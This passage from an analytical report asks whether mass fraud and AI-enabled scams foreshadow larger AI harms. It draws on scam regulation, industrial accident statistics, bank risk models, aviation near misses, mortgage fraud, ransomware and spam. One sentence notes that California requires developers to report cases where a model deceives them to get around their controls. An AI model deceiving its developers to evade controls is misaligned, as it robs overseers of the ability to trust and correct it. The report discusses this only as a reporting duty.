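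Singapore has instead dealt with some of those scams by putting duties on messaging and calling services. In August 2026, it told seven of them, including WhatsApp and Telegram, to make it harder for strangers to contact people and to stop fake accounts from posing as officials. AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026) reports that the aim is to curb investment scams. In a Morocoin-style scam, the "professor" does most of the persuading on these services.

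The EU has chosen a narrow refund rule. A European Parliament committee backed it on 1 December 2026, and a final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Within 15 business days, banks will have to either refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their own bank or give reasons for refusing. They can refuse only if they have objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

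The refund rule would cover people fooled by a scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank employee, but it doesn't cover those fooled by a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser.

Under the EU deal on payment services, platforms would sometimes have to reimburse banks that had refunded fraud victims, according to René Repasi, one of Parliament's negotiators (Agence Europe, *Payment services*). The deal also limits whose financial services large platforms and search engines may advertise, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025). The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they can't affect losses before about autumn 2028.

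### Slowing payments down

Banks can also give people time to notice a scam by delaying risky payments, as Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) recommend in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

Some argue that slow response has become a bigger weakness than inaccurate detection. Older wire frauds typically took two or three days, while in some deepfake cases the money left within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact. A fraud model that detects a scam after an hour can't prevent the loss if the money left after 20 minutes.

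One proposal is to run several different models and hold a payment when their results differ. Staff would then phone the customer on a number already on file, never one supplied with the request. The call adds about three minutes. Checks on large, legitimate payments might take 15 to 20 minutes in total, and fraud departments could cost 10% to 15% more to run during the first six to twelve months.

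The evidence for the whole package is thin. The paper's example bank is hypothetical, and the paper gives a Hong Kong deepfake loss as $3.2 million, although the news report it cites puts the loss at $25 million. It also cites a 20% fall in UK APP cases in 2024, but banks had changed many things at once. The paper's argument about timing is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether the scammer used AI.

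Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many honest payments it holds up. In an invented example, a bank holds 1,000 payments for 20 minutes each. Ten are scams worth £5,000 apiece, and staff stop four of them, saving £20,000. The other 990 customers wait 330 hours between them. The delay therefore saves about £61 for each hour that honest customers wait, which is probably worthwhile for most payments but not for one where the delay would make the customer lose a house purchase.

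Twenty minutes won't help a victim much if they have trusted the scammer for weeks, and scammers can coach people on how to answer the bank's questions. UK banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to break "the spell".

Under a UK scheme called the Banking Protocol, bank staff who suspect that a customer is being scammed call the police while the customer is still in the branch. Staff made 12,034 such calls in 2025, and UK Finance estimates that the scheme prevented the theft of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, roofers followed two vulnerable customers to the bank to collect another £15,000, and police arrested the roofers outside.

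Under the EU's new rules, if a customer raises a payment limit by app or phone, the higher limit takes effect only after four hours by default. Customers can switch off this delay, but that change is also delayed, so a scammer can't talk someone through both steps in one call.

### Is slowness fixed?

The UK's banks behaved differently from Meta, which suggests that the speed of oversight depends on who bears the losses. Many banks strengthened their controls before the rule took effect, and those with the most to lose generally improved most. Getting the rule was the slow part. The three jurisdictions also differ a lot in how long companies have to comply after the main decision.

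| Rule | Main decision | Companies must comply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK refunds | December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months |
| Australian framework | February 2025 | March 2027 | 25 months |
| EU payment rules | November 2025 | about autumn 2028 | nearly 3 years |

The UK had some advantages. It already had a regulator with power over payments, and the larger banks had been refunding victims voluntarily. Banks also need a licence and hold the victim's account, so the authorities know whom to charge. The other two laws cover more industries, which partly explains why they took longer.

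National trends also suggest that some governments can keep up with fraud. Between 2022 and 2025, reported losses fell by about 30% in Australia, while losses reported to the US FTC rose by more than 75%, even though many of the same platforms operate in both countries. Differences in reporting may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the institutional claim, that governments take years to make a company pay for a harm it could help prevent, and that many companies do too little until then. The claim is too strong if it means that companies always respond slowly. So far, the evidence that having to pay changes companies' behaviour comes mostly from banks. Australia's platforms will be a harder test from March 2027, because they face penalties for failing to act but don't hold the victims' money.

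## Can frequent small harms predict rare large ones?

Workplace safety specialists have argued for more than 90 years about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich concluded from an insurance company's records that for every serious injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He drew these numbers as a triangle with the serious injury at the top. He thought that minor and serious accidents generally had the same causes, so a company could prevent the worst accidents by dealing with the small ones.

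Anyone who reads a rise in AI scams as a forecast of an AI catastrophe is making much the same inference.

### The accident triangle

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, reports that the original data are unavailable and Heinrich's definitions of serious and minor injuries are unclear. Later researchers got different ratios. For each major injury, a 1969 study found 10 minor injuries and 600 accidents without injury, while a 1972 study found 19 and 175. The ratio also varies between industries. British figures from the 1990s show 3,569 non-injury events for each reportable injury in construction, but 126 in oil production.

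The varying ratio matters more because injuries and deaths don't reliably rise and fall together. Since the 1990s, injury rates have fallen much faster than death rates. In construction, US states with fewer reported injuries tended to have more deaths. Poor reporting may explain much of this, because an employer can hide a sprained back more easily than a death.

The safety writer Fred Manuele calls it a myth that reducing minor injuries prevents major ones. His critic Paul Difford replies that no evidence proves Heinrich wrong, but also doubts that serious injuries would fall in proportion to minor ones.

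Yorio and Moore (2018) ran a much better test in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, which followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death, first for each type of event alone, and then after adjusting for hours worked and the other types of event.

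| Event in the previous year | Considered alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link between smaller incidents and deaths came from mine size, since larger mines have more accidents of every kind. After adjustment for size, lesser injuries did not predict deaths, but events that hurt nobody still had a small effect. Ten more such events in a year would raise the odds of a death by about 22%.

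Events that injure no one are a better warning than injuries, probably because mines have to report these events only when they are dangerous, as roof falls, gas ignitions and hoist failures are. A roof fall that misses everyone could easily have killed someone, which is seldom true of a twisted ankle.

Yorio and Moore's study can't show whether small accidents predict disasters, because they counted a year with one death the same as a year with many.

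### A refinery with a good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without removing any. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level gauge covered only five feet near the bottom. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

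Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, pressure opened the relief valves, and fuel shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 others, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". BP's formula counted a death the same as any other recorded injury, and three workers died at the site in 2004. BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

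The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Other companies and the federal workplace safety regulator used injury rates the same way. The regulator's focus on sites with high injury rates left it less attention for rare disasters.

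BP's low injury rate was misleading because falls and cuts have different causes from an overfilled tower. BP could reduce injuries by teaching people to wear harnesses and drive carefully, without repairing any gauges. Shortly before the explosion, workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe.

BP did record some of the relevant dangers. Incidents in which materials escaped containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, but managers didn't use that count to run the site. The control system also held data on five years of earlier startups of the tower. In more than three-quarters of them, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour.

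There had also been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. Three appeared in no BP database, and BP had filed the other five as environmental releases. The summary of the Chemical Safety Board's report states that nobody investigated any of the eight, but a later chapter states that BP investigated two as safety incidents.

The small events at Texas City that foreshadowed the disaster were the ones in which the same equipment failed in the same way. This evidence calls for some caution, because the Board went looking for warnings after the explosion. Other refineries may have had just as many leaks without a disaster, and an investigation of one explosion wouldn't show that. But there was reason to worry about the tower even without statistics, because an engineer could explain exactly how overfilling it would send fuel out of the stack.

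Total fraud losses have some of the weaknesses of BP's injury rate. Fraud is frequent and its losses are easy to add up, but measures that reduce them may do nothing about a larger danger. Australia's reported scam losses fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2025, while AI models became far more capable. A minister who judged the danger from AI by scam losses would have concluded that it was shrinking.

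### What small losses reveal about the tail

Even when small and large losses have the same cause, it is hard to infer the chance of a very large loss from a collection of small ones. Fraud losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. A common way to describe such losses is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

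P(X > x) = (m/x)^a.

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and a determines how quickly large losses become rare. A lower a means a heavier tail. The chance that a loss exceeds ten times the minimum is 3.2% with a = 1.5 and 1% with a = 2. The ratio between these probabilities increases for larger losses.

| Size of loss | Chance of exceeding it, a = 1.5 | Chance of exceeding it, a = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
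| 10 times the minimum | 1 in 32 | 1 in 100 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1 million | 32 |
| 1 million times | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1,000 |

Suppose a country has a million scams a year and the smallest costs $100. If a = 1.5, the country should expect a loss of more than $100 million about once in a thousand years. If a = 2, it should expect one about once in a million years. The average loss barely reflects this difference, since it is $300 in the first case and $200 in the second.

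More data can narrow the range. For a true Pareto distribution, the standard error of the estimated a is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 100 losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8, and a loss a million times the minimum is more than 3,000 times as likely at the low end as at the high end. With 10,000 losses, the interval runs from about 1.47 to 1.53, and the likelihoods differ by a factor of about 2.3.

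Nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest loss on record. This is a bigger problem than sampling error, because fraud investigators have far more than 10,000 losses to work with.

For example, suppose a is 2 for losses up to 1,000 times the minimum, but 1.5 for larger ones. A loss of at least a million times the minimum is about 32 times as likely as it would be if a stayed at 2. Someone with 10,000 records would almost certainly miss the change, because there is only about a 1% chance that any of those losses exceeds 1,000 times the minimum.

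The curve can also stop at some maximum loss. A scammer can't take more than a victim owns or can borrow, which limits the loss per victim. The woman in Ontario lost more than a thousand times the median scam loss in Gallup's survey, but a million times that median would be $500 million, which hardly any consumer has.

A curve fitted to frequent small harms may not predict a catastrophe with a different cause. Records of a billion scams, for example, would not help estimate the likelihood of an engineered pandemic. Estimating that risk would require studying what stops people from making and releasing a pathogen.

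### Banks and the thousand-year loss

Banks spent years trying to estimate the risk of rare disasters from their ordinary losses, with far better records than anyone has of AI incidents. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, required them to hold money against operational risk. Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, including fraud by employees or outsiders.

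Under the Basel II rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate its operational risk capital if its regulator approved. The model had to estimate losses at a 99.9% confidence level over one year, as *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) explains. This means the capital should cover a year's losses in all but the worst one in a thousand years.

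In the usual method, a bank estimated how many losses it had each year and how their sizes were distributed. It then simulated many thousands of years and found the annual total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeded. No bank had close to a thousand years of records, so the rules also called for data from other banks, scenarios drawn up by experts, and assessments of the bank's own controls.

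Estimates of rare losses depend heavily on the tail of the distribution. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 100 losses a year of at least $100,000 each, and wants to know how large a loss to expect once in a thousand years. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the answer is about $215 million with a tail exponent of 1.5 and $32 million with an exponent of 2. If the bank estimates the exponent at 1.5 from ten years of perfect records, the 95% confidence interval for the loss still runs from about $138 million to $358 million, even assuming that losses keep following the same distribution.

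In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing banks' internal models. The Committee objected that the models were inherently complex and that banks built them in too many different ways. This made banks' results hard to compare, and people had lost confidence in the capital ratios that depended on the models. A revision in December 2017 confirmed the change, according to *Basel III and standardised approaches to capital* by ORX, an industry association for operational risk.

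The Committee objected that the models gave answers too inconsistent to base rules on. It did not conclude that small losses contain no information about large ones. The inconsistency was probably partly statistical, because a bank could choose among several curves that fitted its ordinary losses about equally well but gave different estimates of the thousand-year loss. Banks also had a reason to prefer a curve that gave a lower estimate, since it let them hold less capital. When BNP Paribas shelved its model, its operational-risk charge rose by 60%, according to a headline on Risk.net's topic page *SMA*. That doesn't prove the old figure was too low, because the standard formula could be too strict.

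The replacement is a formula that combines figures from a bank's financial statements with its past losses. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani argued in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) that the formula proposed that year was unstable and insensitive to risk, and that regulators should standardise the internal models instead of scrapping them.

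There is good evidence that past losses help with the more modest task of predicting a bank's later exposure to large losses. *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (Curti and Migueis, 2016) found this for US banks, and found that the number of past losses was especially informative. Their later paper, *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, found that the relationship held for every type of operational loss. Curti and Migueis think past losses probably reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk.

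This supports a version of Heinrich's idea in which the shared cause is bad management. It is also much easier to tell which of two banks is more exposed than to estimate either one's thousand-year loss. A regulator can use that comparison to decide which bank to inspect, even if nobody can estimate the loss.

But frequent small harms don't reliably predict rare large ones. Hambuckers and Kneib studied monthly losses at a major European bank and found that when financial markets were very uncertain, a large number of recent losses predicted less extreme losses later. One possible reason is that a run of losses makes a bank more careful. An organisation can also be good at preventing the harms it counts but poor at preventing others. BP, for example, managed everyday injuries fairly well but managed the risk of explosions badly.

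For AI, the banking research suggests watching the organisation that might cause the large harm. Repeated small security failures at an AI developer are some reason to expect a big one there. A scam advert on Facebook is some evidence of how good Meta's controls are, but very little evidence about the controls of a company that doesn't sell adverts.

### Near misses in aviation

Small events are more useful when they share a mechanism with large ones and someone investigates them in detail, as in aviation. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses as well as accidents, without assigning blame.

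After a near miss, an investigator reconstructs what happened, works out which safeguards failed and which one prevented a crash, and asks where else the same failure could occur. A single near miss can justify changing a procedure if the investigator understands it well enough. Avoiding blame matters because people otherwise keep quiet. Eight days before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 18 months, and that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

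Investigators can use near misses to estimate the chance of an accident. Suppose a plane crashes only if three safeguards fail on the same flight, and each fails independently on one flight in 100. A crash then happens on one flight in a million, too rarely for most airlines to measure. But exactly two safeguards fail on about 297 flights in every million. By studying these flights, investigators can learn how often each safeguard fails and calculate the risk of a crash without waiting for one.

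This example happens to produce almost exactly Heinrich's ratio of 300 harmless events for each serious one. But the ratio depends on how often the safeguards fail. If each failed on one flight in ten, there would be only 27 near misses for each crash. This is another reason not to expect one ratio to fit every industry.

The calculation goes wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose that on one flight in 100,000, an exhausted crew makes all three fail together. The crash rate then rises from one in a million to 11 in a million. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters can teach AI developers, warns that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities together and then dismiss the result. At Texas City, the gauge and the alarm both failed, the shift lacked an extra operator, and those on duty had probably been working 12-hour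 days for at least 29 days in a row. Years of cost-cutting had left much of the equipment in disrepair and reduced staffing and training.

Aviation also shows how evidence from a similar system can mislead. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. There were important differences in the airliner, which Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues also find that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster but failed to act on them, so a good investigation is useful only if someone then fixes the problem.

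Investigators could examine AI scams case by case, as they do aviation incidents. They might take one deepfake advert and trace which AI tool made it, which checks the scammer got past, and what, if anything, stopped a victim from paying. The findings would be informative about a larger risk if an attacker would have to get past the same checks to cause the larger harm. Counting more adverts would not show whether the checks are the same.

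*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no widely used system tracks near misses in AI. The EU's AI Act mostly requires companies to report a serious incident only after harm has occurred. California's law on advanced AI covers the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury. But developers there must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt.

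Gomez and colleagues point out that these laws also judge each incident separately. They propose grouping incidents with the same root cause, as EU rules already require for computer failures at financial firms. A thousand small scams that exploited the same flaw in a model could then prompt one serious investigation, even if none would have alone.

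## Has mass fraud or cybercrime given a true warning before?

Mortgage fraud in the United States grew for years before the 2008 financial crisis. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, began as a nuisance for home users and later stopped a fuel pipeline. Email spam grew just as alarmingly, and many people expected it to ruin email, but it did not.

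### The FBI's warning about mortgages

In September 2004, Chris Swecker, the FBI's head of criminal investigations, told reporters that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic". Banks and mortgage companies had filed more than 12,100 reports of suspicious activity in nine months, compared with 4,220 in 2001, according to CBS News' *FBI* (2004). The FBI had 533 open investigations, up from 102. According to the Los Angeles Times' later article *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*, Swecker also said the FBI thought it could prevent a problem on the scale of the savings-and-loan crisis, the wave of American bank failures in the 1980s and early 1990s.

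The next month he explained the danger to Congress in *Statement of Chris Swecker* (2004). Lenders were selling their loans to investors or using them as collateral. When a fraudulent loan went bad, the lender might have to buy it back, and in extreme cases an investment backed by such loans would be worthless. He warned that if fraud became systemic, it would put financial institutions at risk and hurt the stock market. Swecker admitted that the true level of fraud was "largely unknown", because much of the industry had no duty to report it. He asked for a reporting requirement, with legal protection for companies that reported.

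The number of reports kept rising, as these yearly counts from FinCEN's *Mortgage Loan Fraud Reporting Trend* show.

| Year | Reports of suspected mortgage fraud |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 1,720 |
| 2001 | 4,696 |
| 2003 | 9,539 |
| 2004 | 18,391 |
| 2005 | 25,989 |
| 2006 | 37,313 |
| 2007 | 52,868 |

Part of this growth came from banks reporting more of everything. Reports of mortgage fraud rose 1,411% between 1997 and 2005, while suspicious activity reports of all kinds rose 543%, according to *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr*. The number of mortgage fraud reports therefore grew 15-fold, but their share of all reports grew only about 2.3-fold. Inman's *Trends in mortgage fraud schemes exposed* noted in 2006 that lenders might be making more fraudulent loans or just noticing more of them.

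The reports also missed most of the problem. Swecker cited a forecast of $2.5 trillion in new mortgages for 2004. If the average loan was $200,000, that was 12.5 million loans, or one fraud report for every 680 loans. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on the crisis, cites a finding that 48.8% of the loans behind mortgage securities without government backing had at least one of three kinds of false information. The two figures cover different sets of loans, but that can't explain such a large gap.

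Swecker's warning came about a year and a half before house prices peaked and four years before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In November 2006, after prices had peaked, FinCEN (2006) published its own analysis of the rise.

### Why little followed

After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI moved agents from financial crime to terrorism. Between the 2000 and 2004 financial years, the number of agents working on white-collar crime fell from 2,385 to 1,882, and they opened 40% fewer cases, according to *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI had 120 agents on fraud cases in 2007, compared with about 1,000 during the savings-and-loan crisis, according to JURIST's *FBI shifting focus from counterterrorism to combating fraud* (2009). At the end of the 2007 financial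 year, the FBI had just over 1,200 mortgage investigations open, about one for every 39 of the 46,717 reports banks had filed that year, based on figures in Inman's *FBI boosts mortgage fraud caseload* (2008).

According to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Swecker had asked for more. He told the commission that his superiors at the FBI, the Justice Department or the White House budget office cut his requests, and called the effort an "uphill slog". Congress didn't pass the reporting duty he wanted, so large lenders such as Ameriquest and New Century stayed outside the reporting system. He also had no contact with banking regulators while in the job.

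The Justice Department defended its record in written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), pointing out that the combined number of staff working on bank and securities fraud had risen since 2001 and that the FBI had concentrated on cases worth more than $1 million. In the second half of 2005, Operation Quick Flip produced 156 indictments and 89 convictions in cases with losses of over $600 million. That was a respectable result for a police operation, but the losses equaled only about 0.02% of one year's mortgage lending.

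More agents might not have been enough. William Black, a former banking regulator, argued that the FBI was chasing criminal gangs outside the banks while lenders were colluding in the fraud. Credit Writedowns' *FBI warns of mortgage fraud 'epidemic'* (2010) adds that a lender has no incentive to report a fraud it is part of. Swecker's programme targeted insiders such as brokers and appraisers, but it treated the lender as their victim.

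The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had the most power to help. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that it alone could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and that it did not. The Federal Reserve could have required every lender to check borrowers' salaries, whereas the FBI could arrest a broker for inventing one.

Banks also had much better evidence than the government. Clayton Holdings checked samples of mortgages for banks that planned to bundle them into securities. From January 2006 to June 2007 it rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed, and the banks accepted 39% of those rejected loans anyway. Clayton's president told the Commission that he offered such results to credit rating agencies, and that they turned him down because using the data would have lowered the ratings they gave and lost them business. Clayton was measuring how often a safeguard failed,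 as a count of overfilled towers would have at Texas City.

Alberto Gonzales, attorney general from 2005 to 2007, told the Commission that nobody could credibly argue that mortgage fraud mattered more than the war on terror, since the fraud didn't kill anyone. His answer weakens the institutional claim. The government neglected fraud partly because it was responding forcefully to a danger it considered greater, so its slowness on fraud is weak evidence of how it treats threats to life.

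### Did fraud cause the crisis?

Griffin argues that fraud was central to the 2008 financial crisis. He cites research in which house prices fell 32.5% in postcodes with a lot of mortgage fraud and 5.4% in those with little. On this account, dishonest lenders gave loans to people who couldn't afford them, the extra buyers pushed prices up, and prices collapsed when the borrowers defaulted. Banks have paid at least $137 billion in public settlements over their part in the crisis.

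Griffin acknowledges that most of this research cannot cleanly separate cause from correlation, and that other economists give more weight to speculation by house buyers. He also has an interest in the question, as an owner of one company that consults on mortgage fraud and another involved in litigation against banks. By contrast, the FBI's deputy director, John Pistole, told Congress after the crisis that mortgage and related corporate fraud "were not the main sources" of it, though he thought it would be irresponsible to neglect their impact.

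Fraud reports could have been a useful warning even if Pistole was right, because fraud and bad loans to honest borrowers both came from lax lending. A lender that doesn't check incomes will lend to someone who falsely claims to earn $100,000, and also to an honest person whose payments are about to double. If house prices fall and neither borrower can refinance, both default.

But lax lending alone doesn't explain why the losses nearly brought down the financial system. The Commission also blamed heavy borrowing by financial firms, much of it overnight, and derivatives that multiplied the losses. Some investment banks had about $1 of their own money for every $40 of assets, so a 2.5% fall in the value of those assets could wipe out the bank. Swecker correctly identified where the losses would start, but nobody could have predicted their scale from fraud reports without also looking at banks'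 balance sheets.

Even the crisis didn't keep the FBI focused on mortgage fraud for long. The bureau received $196 million to investigate such fraud from 2009 to 2011, yet the number of agents investigating it fell in 2011. A later audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's criminal division had ranked mortgage fraud as the lowest threat in its lowest category. This counts against the alarm claim, since a disaster far larger than any wave of consumer scams did not make mortgage fraud a lasting priority.

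### Ransomware moves to bigger victims

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, encrypted the files on a victim's computer, and its operators typically demanded about $300 for the key. It had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, according to the US Justice Department. Ransomware already existed, but other criminals learned from CryptoLocker how well strong encryption and bitcoin payments worked together.

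| Year | Victim | Ransom | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Owners of ordinary computers | about $300 each | Lost files |
| 2016 | Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center | about $17,000 | One hospital's computers down for over a week |
| 2021 | Colonial Pipeline | about $4.4 million | Main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast shut for five days |
| 2024 | Change Healthcare | about $22 million | Medical payments and pharmacy claims disrupted across the US for weeks |

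Much stayed the same from CryptoLocker to the Colonial and Change Healthcare attacks. CryptoLocker's victims could pay in bitcoin, and Colonial and Change Healthcare both did. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, over CryptoLocker in 2014, but he remained in Russia, out of their reach. DarkSide, the gang behind the Colonial attack, wrote software that skipped computers set to Russian, which helped the gang avoid trouble with the local police. The FBI later linked DarkSide to many of the developers and money launderers of BlackCat, the gang that attacked Change Healthcare.

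Several other changes, none of which needed AI, had to happen before ransomware could disrupt a whole industry. Gangs began choosing organisations that could pay far more than a household. Intruders explored a company's network by hand, sometimes for days, before encrypting anything, instead of relying on software that spread by itself. Developers rented their ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds, so the people breaking in no longer had to write it. From late 2019, gangs also stole data and threatened to publish it, which put pressure even on companies with good backups.

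The break-ins were often simple. At Colonial, the intruders used a stolen password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. UnitedHealth told Congress that the attackers of its subsidiary Change Healthcare also got in through a remote-access system without a second check.

The biggest change was how many other people depended on the victim. Colonial supplied about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, and Change Healthcare handled around 15 billion health transactions a year. The ransomware hit Colonial's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. UnitedHealth put the cost of the Change Healthcare attack at about $3.1 billion in 2024, roughly 140 times the ransom.

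Ransom payments were therefore a poor measure of the danger. Estimates of CryptoLocker's income range from about $3 million in total to $27 million in two months. If the higher estimate is right, the gang took more from ordinary computer users than BlackCat took from Change Healthcare, but only the BlackCat attack stopped pharmacies from filling prescriptions.

A much more specific warning came before the Colonial attack. In February 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described a ransomware attack on a natural gas compression facility, whose operator had shut down the pipeline for about two days. Fifteen months later, a ransomware attack led Colonial to shut down its pipeline too, on a larger scale. Federal cybersecurity guidance for pipelines had stayed voluntary after the smaller attack, but the government responded to the Colonial attack with the first mandatory rules three weeks later.

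Police pressure on BlackCat was less successful. The FBI seized some of its websites in December 2023 and helped hundreds of victims unlock their files. The gang's administrator responded by encouraging attacks on hospitals, and the attack on Change Healthcare came about two months later.

### Spam and the banks behind it

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, promised that "two years from now, spam will be solved", according to CBS News' *Gates*. Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* reported that spam made up about 60% of email at the time and was growing despite a new American law against it. Microsoft later put spam's share of email at 97%, a figure that Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* cites against Gates's prediction.

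Yet people kept using email because filters blocked most spam. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* distinguishes the volume of spam from its effect on users. If spam is 97% of email and a filter blocks 99% of the spam, the user sees about one spam message for every three real ones. In early 2004, when spam was 60% of email, someone with no filter would have seen three spam messages for every two real ones, nearly five times as many per real message.

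Spam stays profitable despite filtering, so Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a weak point in the business in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and identified sellers of medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed over 100 orders and traced which banks took the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This share is weighted by the volume of spam and assumes that each seller used the same bank throughout, which the test orders mostly confirmed.

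Banks were a good target because they were few and hard to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but a spammer could buy a new address elsewhere for under a dollar. Opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks and required a bank willing to accept risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but they found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

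Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing those banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The card companies acted against individual merchants' accounts instead. Their contracts already barred merchants from selling goods that were illegal in the buyer's country, and a merchant's bank faced rising fines if it ignored a justified complaint (Krebs on Security, 2012). Brand owners and researchers made test purchases and complained about the accounts they found. According to Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*, which quotes Krebs, 12 banks processed most of the purchases, and the card companies usually closed an account within a month of a complaint.

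The effect of such closures depends on how quickly accounts are closed and how quickly sellers can replace them. For example, if complaints get an account closed after 30 days and the seller needs ten days to open another, the seller can take payments 75% of the time. If defenders get the account closed after five days instead, that share falls to a third. Levchenko and colleagues thought American banks could gain this advantage by refusing certain payments to a list of offending banks, since they could update the list faster than sellers could find new banks.

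Sellers adapted here too. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that tried to detect and block test purchases, using ordinary anti-fraud software and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Neither these attempts nor the closures show how much less spam people received, so it is hard to tell how much of any reduction came from filters and how much from payment controls.

Card companies could act without a new law. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) describes how copyright and trademark owners failed to get legislators or courts to impose a binding duty on the companies, then secured a voluntary agreement with help from the US government. The same method would do little against ransomware, because a gang paid in bitcoin has no merchant account to close.

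### How the cases score

The ratings below apply the four tests of a useful indicator to what people could have measured before the outcome. For spam, the feared outcome is that email would stop being a practical way to communicate.

| Test | Mortgage fraud reports | Consumer ransomware | Spam's share of email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed before the outcome | Yes | Yes, by years | No outcome followed |
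| Shared a cause with it | Yes, lax lending | Partly, through payments and safe havens | Partly, but filters broke the link |
| Consistent measurement | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Would have looked different without the outcome | Partly | Hardly | No |

Mortgage fraud rates highest, but its rating on the last test depends on local comparisons. House prices fell much less in places with little fraud, so fraud did distinguish between more and less dangerous lending. Researchers showed this years later by matching loan records. An official in 2004 had only a national count of fraud reports, which would probably have risen in any large lending boom, whether or not a crash followed.

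Consumer ransomware was an early sign that encryption and bitcoin made extortion profitable. It was little help in predicting whether or when an attack would shut down a pipeline, because hundreds of thousands of home infections could have continued for another decade without a gang ever attacking a company like Colonial Pipeline.

### Choosing precedents with hindsight

People remember Swecker's warning because a crisis followed. If house prices had levelled off in 2006, his testimony would have been forgotten, like many other statements by officials who wanted bigger budgets.

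Suppose there have been 100 waves of mass fraud, and ten of them came before a related disaster. Writers remember nine of those ten, but only five of the other 90. Anyone who counts only the remembered cases will conclude that nine of 14, or 64%, gave a true warning, when the real rate is 10%.

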